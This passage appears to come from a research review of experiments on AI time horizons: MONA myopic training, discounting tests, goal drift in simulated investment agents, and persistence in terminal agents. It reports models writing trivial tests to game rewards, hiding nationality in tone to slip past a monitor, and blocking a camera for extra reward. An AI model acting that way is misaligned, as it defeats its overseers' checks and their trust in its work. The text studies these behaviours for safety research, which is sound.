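The cooperation shows only how the agent behaved. In the main version, the agent's whole policy was a single adjustable number that set its chance of defecting, so it could not represent the future.

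Krueger and colleagues largely fixed the problem by moving agents between copies of the game after every round, so that when an agent cooperated, a different agent got the benefit. This did not work well in their simulated news service, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Five years later, a team at Google DeepMind used short-sighted training as a safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that has the highest value of

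$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is a supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Rewards from later steps never count towards earlier ones. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but training encourages only the preparations that look promising to the supervisor. Carlsmith's AI that proposes steps towards a billion dollars works in much the same way.

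In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. One reward depended on whether the tests were correct, and the other on how many of them the code passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the second reward to both steps, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. MONA differed only in crediting that reward to the code-writing step alone. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

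In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances doubtfully, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply. The swap did not affect the MONA version, which was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

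In both experiments, ordinary training taught the model to act at the first step in a way that increased its reward at the second. MONA gave the first step no credit for that later reward, and the behaviour did not develop. This fits Carlsmith's argument that training directly supports concern only for consequences that can affect the training. But both rewards came within a two-step episode, so the experiments do not test for goals that extend beyond an episode. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that MONA only removes an incentive. If other training has given a model a character that favours some longer scheme, the model may still pursue it.

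The researchers found one way to undo the protection. They replaced the supervisor's approval with a score based on the result when a frozen copy of the model finished the loan decision. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality along again. As with population-based training, real later outcomes were again influencing a procedure that looked only one step ahead.

A third experiment varied the optimisation horizon. An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. The agent could earn a second reward by blocking the camera and pushing in another box. With a perfect approval score, one-step training produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. When the researchers added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all,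 but some intermediate horizons still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

This is weak evidence about goals, because the main version of the agent was a table of values calculated for a stated horizon. The calculation included the second reward once the horizon was long enough to reach it. A neural network trained over the same horizon might learn goals that stop there or goals that extend past it, and results from a table cannot show which it would learn.

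### Choosing between sooner and later money

Researchers have also given language models the questions that psychologists use to measure human patience. A common model of the answers values a reward $r$ that arrives after $D$ days at

$$V=\frac{r}{1+kD},$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, compared language models with a human control group whose $k$ was about 0.013. To those people, $100 due in 100 days was worth about $43 today. The models' $k$ was three to eight times lower, which makes the same payment worth about $70 to $86.

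The models' patience was not very consistent. Reasoning before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient. People who discount the future should choose a later payment more often as the extra money grows and less often as the wait lengthens. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that the choices of most models tested, including several that reason first, did not follow this pattern.

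Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested whether a model's choices made sense given a deadline. They offered it either $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, still picked the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended heavily on the order in which the options appeared, while the size of the larger sum and the labels on the options made almost no difference.

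Without a deadline, the same model kept its preference when the researchers swapped the options. A test limited to rewording would have made the preference look solid, but the model could not apply it sensibly once timing mattered. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the deliverable option 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models among them relied on a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

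These results all concern stated preferences. The model doesn't actually wait or get paid, and its pre-training text contains a lot of advice to be patient with money. A model could repeat that advice and still act only for immediate reward when it runs a shop.

The researchers also found a direction in Qwen3-4B's activations that separates short-term from long-term answers. When they pushed the activations along this direction while the model was running, the relative odds of a long-term answer rose about 3.4-fold. The model's free-form writing also shifted from dealing with emergencies towards strategy, although its quality fell when they pushed too hard. Patient answers therefore have an internal cause that researchers can manipulate. It would be stronger evidence if the same push made an agent start investing for later in a task that didn't mention time.

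### How long agents keep an assigned goal

Other experiments give an agent a goal in its instructions and measure how long its actions continue to serve that goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language-model agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agents either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. The agents then faced pressure towards the other goal from news articles and stakeholder emails, but received no order to change.

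The main drift score compares the share of its budget that an agent spends on stocks that suit its goal under pressure with the share in an undisturbed run. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions stated the profit goal only briefly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest. For the emissions goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

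Agents had more trouble when they had to switch goals. A second test required them to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Across the models, agents failed to sell their old holdings more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

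Text length explained little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random sentences, drift grew with the number of replies. They concluded that agents drift mainly by continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. Sinha and colleagues saw something similar in their running-total task.

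Newer models resist pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, showed almost no drift from the profit goal over 30 rounds.

The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that doesn't reason first continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder test that began with 32 rounds of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Part of the apparent drift was confusion about the task, since GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the instructions made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

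In the 2025 study, agents that drifted usually named the wrong goal when asked at the end. In the later study, several of the newer models named the correct goal but still failed to sell the stocks that conflicted with it, so asking them about their goal would not have revealed the drift.

Someone who sees only a model's actions can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that it is deeply committed to a goal when it isn't. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the original instructions to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit, while the version of Claude with reasoning usually switched. Continuing an established pattern explains the trades of the models that kept maximising profit, without any deep commitment to it.

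These experiments bear on Ngo's idea of a robust motivation, one that persists in unfamiliar circumstances. The newer models kept an assigned goal through 30 rounds of pressure but often failed to keep it when the record contained another agent's mistakes. A similar test in a simulated emergency department suggested that the effect of such a record varies greatly with the setting. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

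How long an agent keeps a goal is also separate from how far ahead the goal reaches. An agent could spend 1,000 rounds maximising the current quarter's profit without giving weight to the next quarter. The researchers supplied the goals in the instructions, so the results do not show what goals training had produced.

### Persistence after training on longer recordings

Training can change how long an agent keeps working. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* isolates part of this effect. Its researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,000 recordings of a stronger model completing tasks by typing computer commands. Each copy learned from the same recordings, cut off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The researchers then gave every copy eight attempts at each task in a standard test. These are the numbers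 of successful attempts:

| | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Repairing an old Fortran program's build | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Writing a simple web scraper | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Editing a file in the program Vim | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The Fortran build has to fail before an agent can repair it, so an agent can succeed only by recovering from an error. Short recordings often end before the stronger model has recovered from any error, which may be why the agents trained on them tended to give up early. On the web scraper, by contrast, the agent trained on the longest recordings often broke a working program while trying to fix a small formatting problem. In the Vim task, the same agent averaged 23 rounds per attempt, compared with 13 for the agent trained on 8,000 tokens.

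The results for single tasks are weak evidence at best. The researchers treat a difference of one or two successes in eight attempts as noise, including the drop from 5 to 3 in Vim, and they singled out these tasks after seeing the results. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, 11 tasks improved, 13 got worse and 10 stayed the same. The evidence for the overall pattern is somewhat stronger, since the average successful run grew from 10.8 to 12.7 rounds while total successes hardly changed.

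This persistence is poor evidence of a goal. An agent that wanted the task done would keep going after a failure and stop after a success, but this one also kept going when it already had a working program. Its training is enough to explain this. Training rewarded the agent for reproducing what the stronger model typed next, and longer recordings contain more examples of carrying on. But an agent with a goal might also continue if it could not tell that it had succeeded. Researchers could test which explanation is right by showing the agent clear proof of success partway through, or by having someone else finish the task. If the agent still continued, habit from training would be the better explanation.

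OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes persistence in a far more capable system. During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, staff saw it keep trying where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. This persistence helped with difficult problems but also gave the model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and later restored limited use.

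The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them follow their instructions for longer. Some of the unwanted behaviour may therefore have come from a model that remembered its objective but had forgotten the limits on how to pursue it. This account comes from the developer and doesn't include failure rates or the lengths of training episodes. The model was persisting at tasks that users had set, so its behaviour is not evidence that it had goals beyond the end of a task.

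### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the length of the training episodes and then measures whether the system's goals extend past the end of an episode. The grid experiment in MONA comes closest, but its agent was mainly a table of values. The terminal-agent study varied the length of the recordings, but the longer recordings also meant five times as many hours of training, and the agents learned by imitation rather than from the consequences of their own actions.

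For a direct test, researchers could train three identical copies of one model by reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, for the same total number of steps. One copy would receive credit for consequences up to 10 steps later, another up to 100 and the third up to 1,000. The researchers would then build a choice into the task, such as picking fruit now or planting seeds that ripen long after the episode ends. They would record how much later fruit each copy required to give up one piece now. If Carlsmith's suspicion about longer episodes is right, the third copy should plant for harvests 10,000 steps away much more readily than the first.

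The earlier experiments suggest several precautions. The researchers would also need to test a copy without the training, because language models give patient answers even before it. They could not select versions of a copy by long-run score, because that might bring back the longer horizon they had tried to exclude. They would need to vary the wording and order of the choices, and begin each test without a record of earlier planting or picking, which the agent might simply continue. It would be best to start with small models, because they are less likely to have the situational awareness needed to hide a long-range goal.
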